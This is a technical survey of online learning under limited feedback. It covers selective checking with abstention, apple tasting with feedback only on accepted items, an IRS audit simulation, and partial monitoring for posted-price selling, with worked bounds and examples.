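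After an initial phase in which it checks everything, their learner compares the squared margin with a cutoff proportional to ln t divided by the number of checks so far. The more answers it has, the more accurately it knows the margin, and the smaller the margin it can trust. Apart from logarithms, the rates are:

| α | Checks in T rounds | Regret per round after n checks | The same with full checking |
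|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | T^(2/3) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−2/3) |
| 2 | T^(1/2) | n^(−6/5) | n^(−3/4) |
| Unlimited | ln T | falls exponentially | 1/n |

Selective checking has a better guarantee per check than full checking when α exceeds √3 − 1, or about 0.73. With more noise, meaning a smaller α, the guarantee for full checking is better even per check.

Two details limit how far the result applies in practice. When the margin is small, the learner checks the next message, so the checked messages remain a random sample. The theorem is therefore more about how often to check than about which messages to check, and *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling* (2011), by the same three researchers, describes the method as a weaker variant of their selective sampler. The initial phase is also long, taking at least 16d/λ² checks, where d is the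 number of features and λ measures how much the messages vary in the direction where they vary least. If they vary in every direction, λ is at most 1/d, so with a hundred features the phase takes at least 16 million checks.

### Leaving difficult cases undecided

When a probability is close to 1/2, the learner needs many answers to find out which side of 1/2 it lies on, although guessing the wrong side adds little to the expected loss. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, avoids the need for these answers by letting the learner abstain for a loss of 1/2 − γ (0.4 when γ = 0.1), slightly less than the expected loss of a random guess.

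The learner has a class of functions, each of which assigns a probability of spam to every message. It keeps those that fit the checked answers well enough and finds the range of probabilities they give for a new message. If the range lies entirely on one side of 1/2, the learner classifies the message without a check. If it lies entirely between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner abstains, also without a check. It checks only in the remaining cases, for example when the range is from 0.35 to 0.55.

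In these cases, the range is always wider than γ. That can happen only a limited number of times, because each answer rules out functions that fit badly. For a finite class F, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of checks is less than

17 ln(2|F|/δ) / (2γ²) × (eluder dimension)

The eluder dimension measures how many messages in a row can be surprising despite the answers to the earlier ones. With 100 functions, δ = 1% and γ = 0.1, the limit on the number of checks is about 8,400 times this dimension. Neither this limit nor the one on regret depends on T, and both hold even if an adversary chooses the messages, provided the answers follow one of the functions in the class. For infinite classes and independent messages, Zhu proves that the number of checks grows only as a power of the logarithm of the required accuracy.

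These results compare the learner with the best classifier that must always decide. If they compared it with the best classifier that may abstain, the learner would have to distinguish a probability of 0.599 from one of 0.601, and the reduction in labels would disappear.

Abstention also helps because checking by uncertainty can waste checks on answers that cannot be predicted. Suppose a learner has 10,000 checks and uses one whenever it cannot exclude a probability of 1/2. One message in 20,000 has an answer that is predictable once the learner has seen an example, and the answers to all the others are coin flips. The learner uses all its checks on the first 10,000 messages, and there is about a 61% chance that none of those messages is the predictable kind. Zhu's learner, which can abstain, soon identifies the coin flips and saves its checks.

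If a reviewer can decide the uncertain cases, the learner may never need to guess. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) assume that the inputs belonging to each answer form a convex region, one without dents or holes. The learner decides a case alone only if the case lies between earlier ones to which the reviewer gave the same answer, so the learner is never wrong. When inputs are drawn independently in d dimensions, the regret over T rounds grows as (ln T)^d. With two answers and inputs spread evenly over a line, a million rounds require only about 50 calls to the reviewer. But in six dimensions, (ln T)^d exceeds a million for the same number of rounds, and language models represent texts with hundreds of dimensions. For such data, they propose a version that guesses more often and can make errors.

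### Schedules for a whole run

In *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026) calculate which margins are worth checking at each stage of a run. The earlier rules came from choosing a formula for when to check and then analyzing it. The paper studies linear classifiers with many features, assuming that inputs are random and Gaussian and that some linear classifier predicts every answer correctly. A checked case receives the reviewer's answer, so errors can occur only on unchecked cases.

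If an error adds a loss of 1 and a check adds a loss of c, a learner that minimizes its immediate loss checks whenever the probability of an error is at least c. It therefore checks every prediction whose margin is below a cutoff. For a suitable learning rate, the cutoff shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and both errors and checks grow only as ln t. A schedule optimized for the whole run checks more at the start, because early answers prevent later errors. Its advantage over the first rule grows with c.

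If only the final accuracy matters and the number of checks is fixed, it is better to check cases with intermediate margins. In this learning rule, the size of a correction is proportional to the margin, so cases close to the boundary change the classifier very little. Cases far from the boundary are rarely errors. The optimized schedule of intermediate margins gave a lower final error than checking at random or checking the smallest margins, especially when checks were few.

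Cui and colleagues also compared a cutoff of K/t with checking at random at a constant rate, the b/(b + |margin|) rule and other older margin rules. They used simulated data with 200 features and chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia, and set the penalty for each check at 0.2. The shrinking cutoff compared favorably with the older rules on both datasets. However, they chose the best of 50 settings for each rule after seeing the results, which an organization cannot do in advance. When they took K from the theory instead, the cutoff performed worse as the penalty for checking increased.

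For neural networks, the output margin can be a poor guide to which cases are worth checking. In an example with two hidden units, the cases worth checking barely overlapped with those that had a small output margin. The cases worth checking were calculated using the true classifier, which a learner does not know.

### Confident errors

A learner that checks mainly when it is uncertain seldom detects its confident mistakes. Suppose spammers change their wording, and the filters with nearly all the weight miss the new messages while a few others catch them. The learner will be confident that these messages are legitimate, so it will seldom check them. The same problem arises when a system sends a language model's answers to a reviewer only if the model's confidence is low.

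The regret guarantee of Castro and colleagues still holds despite this because of the term η/3. Suppose that, in the example with a hundred filters, the wrong filters outweigh the others by a million to one. The learner then checks only about one message in 500. But importance weighting multiplies the observed loss by about 500, so a single checked error cuts the weight of the wrong filters to about 5% of its previous value. On average, the logarithm of the weight ratio falls as fast as with full checking, and in both cases the two groups have equal weight after about 2,300 errors. To gain so much weight, the wrong filters must first have made about 2,300 fewer errors than the others, so the new errors only offset that earlier advantage.

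Without the term η/3, the learner would check one message in 250,000. At this weight ratio, the regret proof requires it to check at least one in about 1,450.

The perceptron rule has no fixed minimum checking rate, but its margins grow only through corrections. With message vectors of length 1, the margin after K corrections is at most √K. After 100 corrections with b = 1/2, the learner therefore still checks at least 4.8% of the messages.

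Zhu's rule and the K/t cutoff let the probability of a check fall to zero, so their guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. Zhu assumes a fixed probability of spam for each message, and Cui and colleagues assume a fixed boundary between the classes. If the right answers change in a region where the learner no longer checks, it will not detect the change. Cavallanti and colleagues also assume a fixed distribution when they derive their rates. Réveillard and colleagues need independent draws to keep the number of calls low. If an adversary chooses the cases instead, it can place each new one in the middle of the remaining gap between two regions, which makes the regret proportional to T.

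An organization can add a minimum rate of random checks to any of these rules. A rate of 0.2% requires 2,000 checks per million messages, and an error that affects every message then has only a 5% chance of going undetected for 1,500 messages. To correct the error once it is detected, the learner's update must also give the rare contradicting answer enough weight, as importance weighting does.

When all the filters make the same error, no choice of weights can correct it, and a new filter is needed. Such errors don't add to regret, because no filter did better, and they can't be detected through disagreement. But checking at the minimum rate still gives a random sample of the messages on which the filters agree. If the filters agree on nearly all of a million messages and are wrong on 10% of those, about 2,000 checks will find about 200 errors, which is enough to estimate the error rate with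 a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

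## Apple tasting: feedback only on accepted items

In the methods above, the learner can check any item, whatever it decides about it. In apple tasting, it sees the right answer only for items it accepts. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced the game in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992) and published a longer version of the paper in 2000. The learner accepts an item by predicting 1 (good) and rejects it by predicting 0 (bad). Accepting a bad item or rejecting a good one adds a loss of 1.

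A bank, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A customs officer learns whether a container holds contraband only by opening it, so here "accept" means "inspect", and a container with contraband counts as "good". Authors differ on which prediction reveals the answer. In the parole example that Raman and colleagues give, 1 stands for "will reoffend", so the prediction 0 brings feedback. Below, "accept" always means the decision that reveals the answer.

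A learner finds out when it has wrongly accepted an item but not when it has wrongly rejected one, although both mistakes count equally. Suppose a bank refuses everyone without a credit history because its current rule predicts that they will default. If the rule is wrong, the bank loses a good customer each time and never finds out, however many loans it grants to other applicants. A learner that rejects everything can be wrong in every round forever. To avoid this, a learner must sometimes accept items that it expects to be bad.

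### Random acceptances

Helmbold and colleagues found a general way to convert an ordinary learner, designed for full information, into an apple-tasting learner. Suppose some rule in the class is perfect, and the ordinary learner makes at most M₊ false acceptances and M₋ false rejections. The converted learner accepts whenever the ordinary one would. When the ordinary one would reject, it still accepts with a small probability p. The ordinary learner is updated only on accepted items, using their answers.

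The errors have three sources:

- The ordinary learner makes at most M₊ false acceptances.
- When the ordinary learner wants to reject a good item, the coin exposes the error with probability p. On average, 1/p − 1 such errors pass unnoticed before one comes to light, and at most M₋ can come to light. This adds at most M₋(1/p − 1) errors.
- The random acceptances themselves include at most pT bad items on average.

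The sum is smallest at about p = √(M₋/T), which gives

expected errors ≤ M₊ + 2√(M₋T)

Only the false rejections are multiplied by T, so it matters which kind of error the ordinary learner makes. Suppose each item has 20 yes-or-no features, and an item is good if it has at least one of certain unknown features. The ordinary learner starts by assuming that all 20 features count. Each false acceptance rules out every feature that item has, so the learner makes at most 20 errors and never rejects a good item, which means it needs no random acceptances.

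Now suppose an item is good only if it has all of certain unknown features. The ordinary learner begins by assuming that all 20 are required, and each false rejection shows that at least one is unnecessary. It again makes at most 20 errors, but all are false rejections. For a million items, the converted learner accepts 0.45% of the items it would otherwise reject, and its error bound is about 8,900.

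### One good kind among many

Some of this loss is unavoidable. One example is the class of rules under which exactly one kind of item is good. With full information, the learner rejects everything until a rejected item turns out to be good, so it makes one error. In apple tasting, the number of errors grows as √T.

To achieve this rate, the learner can reject the first √T − 1 items of each kind and accept the next one, which shows whether that kind is good. It falsely rejects at most √T − 1 items, all from the good kind. Each false acceptance uses up √T items of a bad kind, so there are at most √T false acceptances. For a million items, the learner makes at most 1,999 mistakes in total.

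No learner can achieve a better rate. The adversary divides the run into √T blocks of √T identical items, with a new kind in each block. It then works out how the learner would behave if every accepted item turned out to be bad:

- If, in every block, the learner would accept at least one item with probability 1/2 or more, the adversary makes all these kinds bad. The good kind never appears, and the learner makes at least √T/2 false acceptances on average.
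- Otherwise, there is a block in which this probability is below 1/2, and the adversary makes the kind in that block the good one. The learner has no sign of this until it accepts one of these items. With a probability above 1/2 it rejects all √T of them, so it again makes at least √T/2 errors on average.

Any learner therefore makes at least 500 errors on some sequence of a million items. If exactly one kind is bad instead, the learner can accept everything until it meets a bad item, so it makes only one error, as it would with full information.

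### The Littlestone dimension

Under full information, the standard measure of a class's difficulty is its Littlestone dimension L, which is the depth of the deepest tree of the following kind. Each branching point holds an item, with one branch for the answer "good" and one for "bad". All paths from the root to a leaf have the same length, and for each path some rule in the class gives exactly the answers along it.

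An adversary can use the tree to force L errors on any deterministic learner. It presents the item at the top, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the other answer, and repeats this to the bottom, where some rule still fits all the answers. A learner can also limit its errors to L by always predicting the answer that would leave the set of rules with the larger dimension. The two sets cannot both have the current dimension, because their trees would then combine into a deeper tree, so each error lowers the dimension by at least 1. Nick Littlestone established this characterization, and Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz extended it to the agnostic setting in *Agnostic Online Learning*.

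With 1,024 possible cutoffs on a credit score, the deepest tree is a binary search, so the Littlestone dimension L is 10. The class with one good kind has L = 1, because the answer "good" leaves only one rule. The class with one bad kind also has L = 1 but is far easier in apple tasting, so L alone does not determine the number of errors in apple tasting.

### Effective width and the three rates

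Raman and colleagues found the missing quantity, the effective width W. They define it with a lopsided tree in which each path ends after a limited number of "good" answers. Equivalently, W − 1 is the smallest number of false rejections that a full-information learner can allow itself and still keep its false acceptances below a fixed limit, however long the run.

If there is one good kind, a learner that allows itself no false rejections must accept every new kind, and its false acceptances grow without limit. Allowing one false rejection removes the need for any false acceptances, so W = 2. If there is one bad kind, W = 1. In the realizable setting, only three rates are possible:

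| Effective width | Expected errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | exactly one kind is bad |
| 2 or more, but finite | √T | exactly one kind is good |
| infinite | T | items are good above an unknown cutoff on a continuous scale |

The upper bounds in the first two rows follow from the conversion with M₋ = W − 1. Raman and colleagues prove the matching lower bound by applying the block argument along a path of the lopsided tree. In the third row, even full information does not help, because the adversary always presents a score in the middle of the range where the cutoff may still lie and tosses a coin for the answer. Every learner is therefore wrong half the time.

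Any finite class has W = 1, because the learner can accept every item that at least one remaining rule labels good, and each false acceptance then eliminates a rule. But the constant can be very large. With 20 features, there are about 1.05 million rules of the form "all of these features are required", and this learner can be wrong on every one of a million items. The bound of 8,900 from random acceptances is far lower, even though it grows with T.

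The best compromise between false acceptances and false rejections depends on the length of the run. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, who repay if their scores reach an unknown cutoff with 1,024 possible values. If the bank avoids all false rejections, it may make 1,023 bad loans before it finds the cutoff. A full-information learner limited to one false rejection makes at most 44 false acceptances. Converting it to work with feedback only on accepted applicants adds 2√10,000 = 200 errors, for a total of at most 244. Allowing two false rejections lowers the 44 to 18 but raises the 200 to 283, for a total of 301.

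### When no rule is perfect

For the agnostic setting, Raman and colleagues adapt exponential weights. If x is the share of the weight on experts that would accept the item, the learner accepts with probability

p = (1 − η)x + η

and uses importance-weighted losses. With N experts and η = √(ln N / (2T)), the expected regret is at most 2√(2T ln N). For a million items and a hundred experts, this is about 6,100, or four times the standard full-information bound.

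The bound is surprisingly low for a learner that may accept only 0.15% of the items. If it checked the same share at random, its bound would be about 78,000. The bound is lower here because acceptance is rare only when nearly all the weight is on experts that reject. A large estimated loss then applies equally to nearly all the weight and changes the experts' shares little. As with the disagreement rule of Castro and colleagues, the proof includes a term of about x(1 − x) divided by the probability of seeing the answer, where x is the share of weight on experts that accept. This probability is at least about x, so the term never exceeds about 1.

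An infinite class first has to be replaced by a finite set of experts. Raman and colleagues simulate the optimal full-information learner and create one expert for each set of at most L rounds in which it might be wrong. One of these experts agrees with the best rule throughout the run. There are about T^L experts, and the logarithm of this number is L ln T, so

√(LT/8) ≤ best achievable regret ≤ 3√(LT ln T)

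The lower bound already holds under full information, so in the agnostic setting the missing feedback increases regret by at most a factor of order √(ln T). It matters more in the realizable setting, which loses most of its advantage if W is at least 2, because regret then grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, whether or not a perfect rule exists.

### Learners that do not use randomness

A bank may find it hard to justify granting loans by coin toss. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that in the realizable setting randomness is never essential. Every class that a randomized learner can learn is also learnable by a deterministic one, with a number of errors of order at most

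√(LT ln T)

For some classes, no deterministic learner can improve on this order. A learner that accepts some items at random makes at most 3√(LT) errors, so a deterministic learner can make more errors by a factor of order √(ln T). Ignoring constants, this factor is about 3.7 for a million rounds and 5.3 for a trillion.

In the agnostic setting, a deterministic learner, such as one that always follows the best expert so far, can have a regret of T/2 over T rounds. An adversary can make the learner wrong in every round, while either "accept everything" or "reject everything" is wrong in at most half of them.

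A deterministic method for apple tasting also follows from work on a different problem. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner and the perfect rule each predict a set of possible answers. The learner's prediction is correct if it contains the actual answer and nothing that the perfect rule excludes. For example, a program that compresses Python code might learn which symbols can come next, sometimes only one and sometimes many.

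Apple tasting translates into this problem if "good" becomes the set {1} and "bad" becomes {0, 1}. Accepting an item then means predicting {1}, and rejecting it means predicting {0, 1}. If the learner predicts {0, 1} for a good item, the answer is 1, which fits both sets, so the error stays hidden, like a false rejection. Kosoy proved that the best deterministic learners have the same worst-case number of errors in both problems. This explains why ambiguous online learning has the same three rates as apple tasting, up to logarithmic factors.

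A slightly simplified version of Kosoy's algorithm starts each of N rules with a weight of 1 and accepts an item if the rules that call it good hold more than a share ε of the total weight. After an acceptance, it removes the rules that were wrong. After a rejection, it multiplies the weight of every rule that called the item good by 1 + ε. If the learner keeps rejecting items that a rule calls good, the rule therefore gains weight until the learner accepts one and finds out whether the rule was right.

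Suppose the learner makes F false rejections and A false acceptances. The perfect rule's weight is then (1 + ε)^F. The total weight grows by a factor of at most 1 + ε² in each rejection and loses more than a share ε in each false acceptance. Since the perfect rule's weight cannot exceed the total,

F + A ≤ (ln N + ε²T) / ln(1 + ε)

With ε = √(ln N / T), this is about 2√(T ln N). For the million items with 20 possible requirements, the learner makes at most about 7,500 errors, slightly below the bound for random acceptances. The extra logarithm appears when the class is infinite and about T^L simulated experts must replace its rules.

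### Choosing the order of the items

A bank can choose the order in which it reviews applications. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner that knows all n items in advance and decides which to consider next. Their examples are a customer choosing apples at a market stall and a company deciding which applicants to interview.

Letting the learner choose the order of the items can greatly reduce its errors. If applicants repay above an unknown cutoff on a continuous scale, an adversary that controls the order can make the learner wrong half the time. A learner that controls the order makes only one error, because it accepts applicants from the highest score downwards until one defaults and then rejects the rest. With one good kind among many, choosing the order does not improve the rate. If there are √n kinds with √n items each, trying every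 kind causes about √n errors, and skipping the good kind causes just as many.

In the realizable setting, Devale and colleagues found four possible rates: constant, growing but no faster than ln n, about √n, and n. The rate is n if the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of items on which the rules produce every combination of answers, is infinite. Cutoffs on a continuous scale have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

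For a finite VC dimension V, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It discards every rule that calls at most s = √(Vn ln n) of the remaining items good.
2. It accepts the item that most of the remaining rules call good, and removes the rules that were wrong about it.
3. It repeats these steps until no rules are left and then rejects all remaining items.

If the algorithm discards the perfect rule in step 1, at most s good items remain for it to reject. In step 2, every remaining rule calls more than s items good, so there is an item that more than a share s/n of the rules call good. Each false acceptance eliminates that share of the remaining rules. There are at most n^V different rules on n items, so none are left after about s false acceptances. The algorithm therefore makes at most 2s + 1 errors, or about 610 for 10,000 items and V = 1.

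The two lower rates also require a limit on the size of certain sets of items. In these sets, one rule labels every item bad and, for each item, another rule labels only that item good. With such a limit, the errors grow at most as ln n. To prove this, Devale and colleagues add rules that combine existing ones and label an item good whenever any of their parts does. By a theorem about such families, there is always an item that at least 38% of the rules label good, so every false acceptance eliminates at least that share. In the agnostic setting, regret is of order √(Vn), up to logarithmic factors, if V is finite.

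### Learning from audited tax returns

A tax authority learns whether a return understates the tax only if it audits the return. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, using data from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS audits suspicious returns, but it also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year for research. Because the IRS records the outcome of every research audit, Henderson and colleagues could simulate an authority that sees only the results of the audits it chooses.

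The simulation covered 2006 to 2014. Each year, the algorithm selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and the results arrived a year later. It chose at random in the first two years and afterwards used a model that predicted how much additional tax an audit would find. It also had to estimate the average understatement across all returns, including those it had not audited. Henderson and colleagues repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data and compared several ways of choosing audits:

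| Selection | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Typical error of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

The typical error is the root mean square, which includes both the bias and the variation between runs.

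The algorithm that always followed its predictions did not get stuck. It found the most tax, although the differences between the first three methods are within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it still audited a varied selection because the model made errors and the returns changed from year to year. They warn that this accidental variety may not be enough in a larger population. The algorithm also started with 1,200 random audits, which a learner in the apple-tasting game does not get.

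Random audits mainly improved the estimate. Making only 60 of the 600 audits random cut the bias by more than half. An estimate from these 60 audits alone would be unbiased in principle, but its standard deviation was 37% of the true average. Adaptive Bin Sampling, which Henderson and colleagues propose, spends 80% of the audits on the highest predictions. It draws the rest at random, with higher probabilities for riskier groups of returns, and applies importance weighting. This removes the bias but leaves a large random error. The model with 10% random audits had the smallest typical error, but its estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, which Henderson and colleagues consider unacceptable for many public purposes.

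The targeted audits were also useful for learning. When the model learned only from the random audits, it found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less tax over the whole period. The IRS trains its own risk score on the random research audits, not on its targeted ones.

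## Pricing from yes-or-no answers: the partial monitoring game

In apple tasting, accepting an item always reveals the right answer. A seller who posts a price learns less, even from a sale. Each customer has a highest price they would pay, but the seller sees only whether they bought. If a customer buys at $10, the seller doesn't find out whether they would have paid $30.

Partial monitoring represents such problems with two matrices, each with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. The loss matrix L contains the losses, and the feedback matrix H contains the signals. The learner knows both matrices in advance. In each round, the learner chooses a row, an adversary chooses a column, and the learner sees only the entry of H in that row and column.

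Suppose the seller can charge $10, $20 or $30, and every customer's limit is one of these amounts. If the customer buys, the loss is the amount by which the seller undercharged. If the customer refuses, the loss is a fixed cost c. In the matrices below, losses are in units of $30, and feedback is 1 for a sale and 0 for a refusal. The three entries in each row are for customers with limits of $10, $20 and $30.

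| Price | Row of L | Row of H |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1, 1) |
| $20 | (c, 0, 1/3) | (0, 1, 1) |
| $30 | (c, c, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

After a refusal, the seller knows it has lost c. After a sale at $10, the loss could be 0, 1/3 or 2/3, and the signal is the same in all three cases, so the seller can't compute even its own loss, which a bandit learner always sees.

This difficulty comes from the fixed cost c. If a refusal cost the seller whatever the customer would have paid, regret would be the best price's revenue minus the seller's. The seller sees its own revenue, so the game would be an ordinary bandit problem.

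### Rebuilding losses from signals

The seller can still work out its average loss from how often customers buy at each price. At $10, the seller undercharges every customer who would buy at $20 by $10, and every customer who would buy at $30 by another $10. The average loss at $10 is therefore one third of the purchase rate at $20 plus one third of the purchase rate at $30.

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2001), in *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss*, turned this idea into a general condition. The learner can rebuild the losses if there is a matrix K of fixed numbers such that

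L = KH

The entry k(i, j) is the factor by which the signal from action j counts towards the loss of action i. In the pricing game, the rows of K are

- $10: (0, 1/3, 1/3)
- $20: (c, −c, 1/3)
- $30: (c, 0, −c)

For the price of $20, multiplying out gives

c × (1, 1, 1) − c × (0, 1, 1) + 1/3 × (0, 0, 1) = (c, 0, 1/3)

which is the second row of L. The calculation starts by charging c for every customer, takes it back for those who would buy at $20, and adds 1/3 for those who would have paid $30.

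Suppose c is 2/3, or $20, and that everyone would buy at $10, 50% at $20 and 20% at $30. The average losses are then $7, $12 and $16, so $10 is the best price. The seller can calculate these averages without knowing any single customer's limit.

### The forecaster, step by step

Each customer sees only one price, so the seller never has all three signals for the same customer. It estimates the missing ones by importance weighting and runs exponential weights on the estimates. With N actions, a round proceeds as follows:

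1. The learner gives each action a probability p. A share 1 − γ of the total probability follows the weights, and the remaining share γ is spread evenly over all actions. This second part is forced exploration.
2. It draws an action I and sees the signal h(I, y), where y is the hidden outcome.
3. For every action i, including those it did not choose, it estimates the loss as k(i, I) × h(I, y) / p(I).
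4. It updates the weights with these estimates, using a learning rate η.

As in any importance-weighted estimate, the division by p(I) cancels on average, leaving the sum of k(i, I) × h(I, y) over all actions I. This sum equals the loss of action i because L = KH.

The table shows the possible estimates for a customer who would pay up to $20, with c = 2/3.

| Price posted | Probability | Signal | Estimate for $10 | Estimate for $20 | Estimate for $30 |
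|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70% | sale | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $20 | 20% | sale | 1.67 | −3.33 | 0 |
| $30 | 10% | refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

The averages equal the true losses of 1/3, 0 and 2/3, although no single row is close to them. A sale at $10 raises the estimated losses of the two higher prices, and only sales at those prices can offset the increase.

### Where the T^(2/3) comes from

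In a bandit problem, the estimate for an action is large only if the learner rarely chooses that action. Such an action also has little influence on the learner's expected loss, so the two effects cancel. In the pricing game, however, the estimate for $10 depends on sales at $20 and $30. A seller who nearly always charges $10 has to divide by the small probabilities of the other two prices, and the resulting errors affect the price the seller uses most.

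Forced exploration limits these errors by keeping every probability at or above γ/N. Let k be the largest entry of K, ignoring signs. The mean square of each estimate is then at most k²N²/γ. The proof for random checks carries over with two changes. Estimates can now be negative, which requires a slightly weaker inequality and a small enough η, and exploration itself can cost up to 1 per exploratory round. The result is

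expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηk²N²T/γ + γT

With the best η, the first two terms add up to 2kN√(T ln N / γ). More exploration lowers this sum but raises γT. The total is smallest at γ = (k²N² ln N / T)^(1/3), where

expected regret ≤ 3γT = 3(k²N² ln N)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

For a million customers, three prices and c = 2/3, the seller should draw the price at random for 1.6% of customers. The regret bound is about 49,000, or $1.47 per customer. If the seller could see its own losses, the standard bandit bound would be about 2,600, or 8 cents per customer. With a thousand times as many customers, the pricing bound falls to about 15 cents per customer, a tenth as much.

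The balance is the same as for a learner that incurs a loss for each check. Here the checks are the γT exploratory rounds, each of which can add as much loss as an error. A seller who doesn't know how many customers will come can lower the exploration rate in proportion to t^(−1/3), for instance from 16% at the thousandth customer to 1.6% at the millionth.

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer originally proved a bound of order T^(3/4), with a logarithmic factor, for this kind of forecaster. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered it to T^(2/3) in *Regret Minimization under Partial Monitoring* (2006) and found a game in which no learner can do better. The calculation above would give T^(3/4) if it used the largest possible square of an estimate, of order 1/γ², instead of the mean square.

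### Other problems in the same form

In a bandit problem, the signal is the loss, so H = L. The matrix K is then the identity matrix, and step 3 becomes ordinary importance weighting.

Apple tasting has two actions and two outcomes. With the columns in the order good, bad, the matrices are:

| Action | Row of L | Row of H | Row of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Reject | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

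The second row of K encodes the loss of rejecting an item as 1 minus the loss of accepting it. The general forecaster guarantees only regret of order T^(2/3) here, although apple-tasting learners can achieve order √T.

Rejecting an item always produces the same signal, which the table codes as 1. If the table coded it as 0, no matrix K would exist, although the learner would have the same information. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer therefore recode the signals before testing the condition. They replace each row of H with one row for each possible signal, with 1 where that signal occurs and 0 elsewhere. They also subtract the same row from every row of L, which leaves regret unchanged because regret depends only on differences between losses. The learner doesn't need to estimate the losses of actions that are never best, though it may still need their signals.

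Their own starting point was the problem of setting how fast a server sends data when the only feedback is whether the connection became congested. Another example was a factory that has to destroy an item to find out whether it works.

### Faster learning about prices

In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) for the pricing game. The difficult cases are near-ties between prices that are not next to each other. Suppose half the customers would pay only $10 and the other half $30. Charging $10 or $30 then loses $10 per customer on average, while charging $20 loses $15. To tell whether $10 or $30 is slightly better, the seller must know how many customers would pay $20 but not $30. The seller can learn this only by posting $20, the worst of the three prices. To compare $10 with $20, the seller needs only the signals from those two prices.

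Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, use this difference when customers' limits are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm drops a price once the answers show with high confidence that another is better. It may use a poor price to settle a comparison, but only up to a cap that grows roughly as t^(2/3). If the distribution is not close to a difficult tie, the algorithm settles these comparisons early, and its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. It does not require advance knowledge of whether the distribution is close to such a tie.

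They compared it with FeedExp3, the algorithm of Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, using five prices. The new algorithm had much lower regret on customer distributions far from difficult ties, but FeedExp3 did slightly better near them.

Another way to learn faster is to get more information from each customer. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (Dai, Lin and Slivkins, 2026) studies a seller that maximizes revenue and can charge any price in a range. Posted prices give regret of order T^(2/3) there too, but for a different reason. The seller sees its revenue but has to compare many prices. With N evenly spaced prices, it loses up to about T/N over T customers by missing the best price, and about √(NT) from bandit learning. These losses balance when N is about T^(1/3), which gives the T^(2/3) rate.

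A menu with a second option removes this disadvantage. Suppose the seller offers the item for $19, or a 10% chance of getting it for $1. Customers who value the item at less than $10 take neither offer, those between $10 and $20 pay $1 for the chance, and those at $20 or above buy the item. The expected revenue is the same as from charging $20 with probability 90% and $10 otherwise, but each customer's choice shows whether they would have bought at $10 and whether they would have bought at $20. The seller can mostly charge the price it thinks best and still test another price on every customer.

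Dai and colleagues prove that a menu of two options is enough for regret of order √T, up to logarithms, when customers' values are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Three are enough when an adversary chooses the values. Even a menu with infinitely many options can't improve on this rate in the worst case. The result assumes that customers weigh small chances exactly, which real buyers may not do, but the second option can instead be a lower-quality version of the product.

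### When the signals are not enough

Suppose the seller can charge only $10 or $30, again with c = 2/3. Everyone buys at $10, and 40% buy at $30. If the other 60% would pay only $10, the average loss is $8 at $10 and $12 at $30. If they would pay $20, the average loss rises to $14 at $10 and stays at $12 at $30. The best price differs between the two cases, but the signals are the same. Any learner therefore charges $10 equally often in both, and in one of them its regret is at least $1.33 per customer, however long it runs.

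Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved that this happens whenever the condition L = KH fails after their adjustments. Two mixes of outcomes then produce the same signals under every action but have different best actions. Such games are called hopeless because regret grows in proportion to T. In all other games, FeedExp3 keeps regret to order T^(3/4), up to logarithms, so no game has a best possible rate between T^(3/4) and T.

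In a hopeless game, a learner can still aim for a weaker benchmark, which Rustichini introduced in *Minimizing Regret* (1999). Each way of choosing actions has a worst-case loss, which is the highest average loss under any mix of outcomes that would produce the same signal frequencies. The benchmark is the lowest of these worst-case losses. In the example, charging $10 could lose up to $14 per customer, while charging $30 loses $12 in either case, so the benchmark is $12. If the other customers would pay only $10, this is $4 worse than the best price, but the seller cannot know that.

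Sometimes the learner has to randomize to reach the benchmark. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, describes a game called "matching pennies in the dark". The learner picks one of two actions, loses 1 if its choice matches the hidden outcome, and receives no information. Either action could lose every round, but choosing by a fair coin toss loses half of them on average, so the benchmark is 1/2. When the signals determine the mix of outcomes, the benchmark is the loss of the best fixed action, as in ordinary regret.

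Rustichini proved that a learner can always reach this benchmark in the long run, but the proof did not provide a practical algorithm. Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz (2008) gave one in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*. Their algorithm estimates the signal frequencies, finds the worst mix of outcomes that fits them, and updates exponential weights with the losses under that mix. In the two-price example, the learner would estimate how many customers buy at $30 and assume that all the others would have paid $20.

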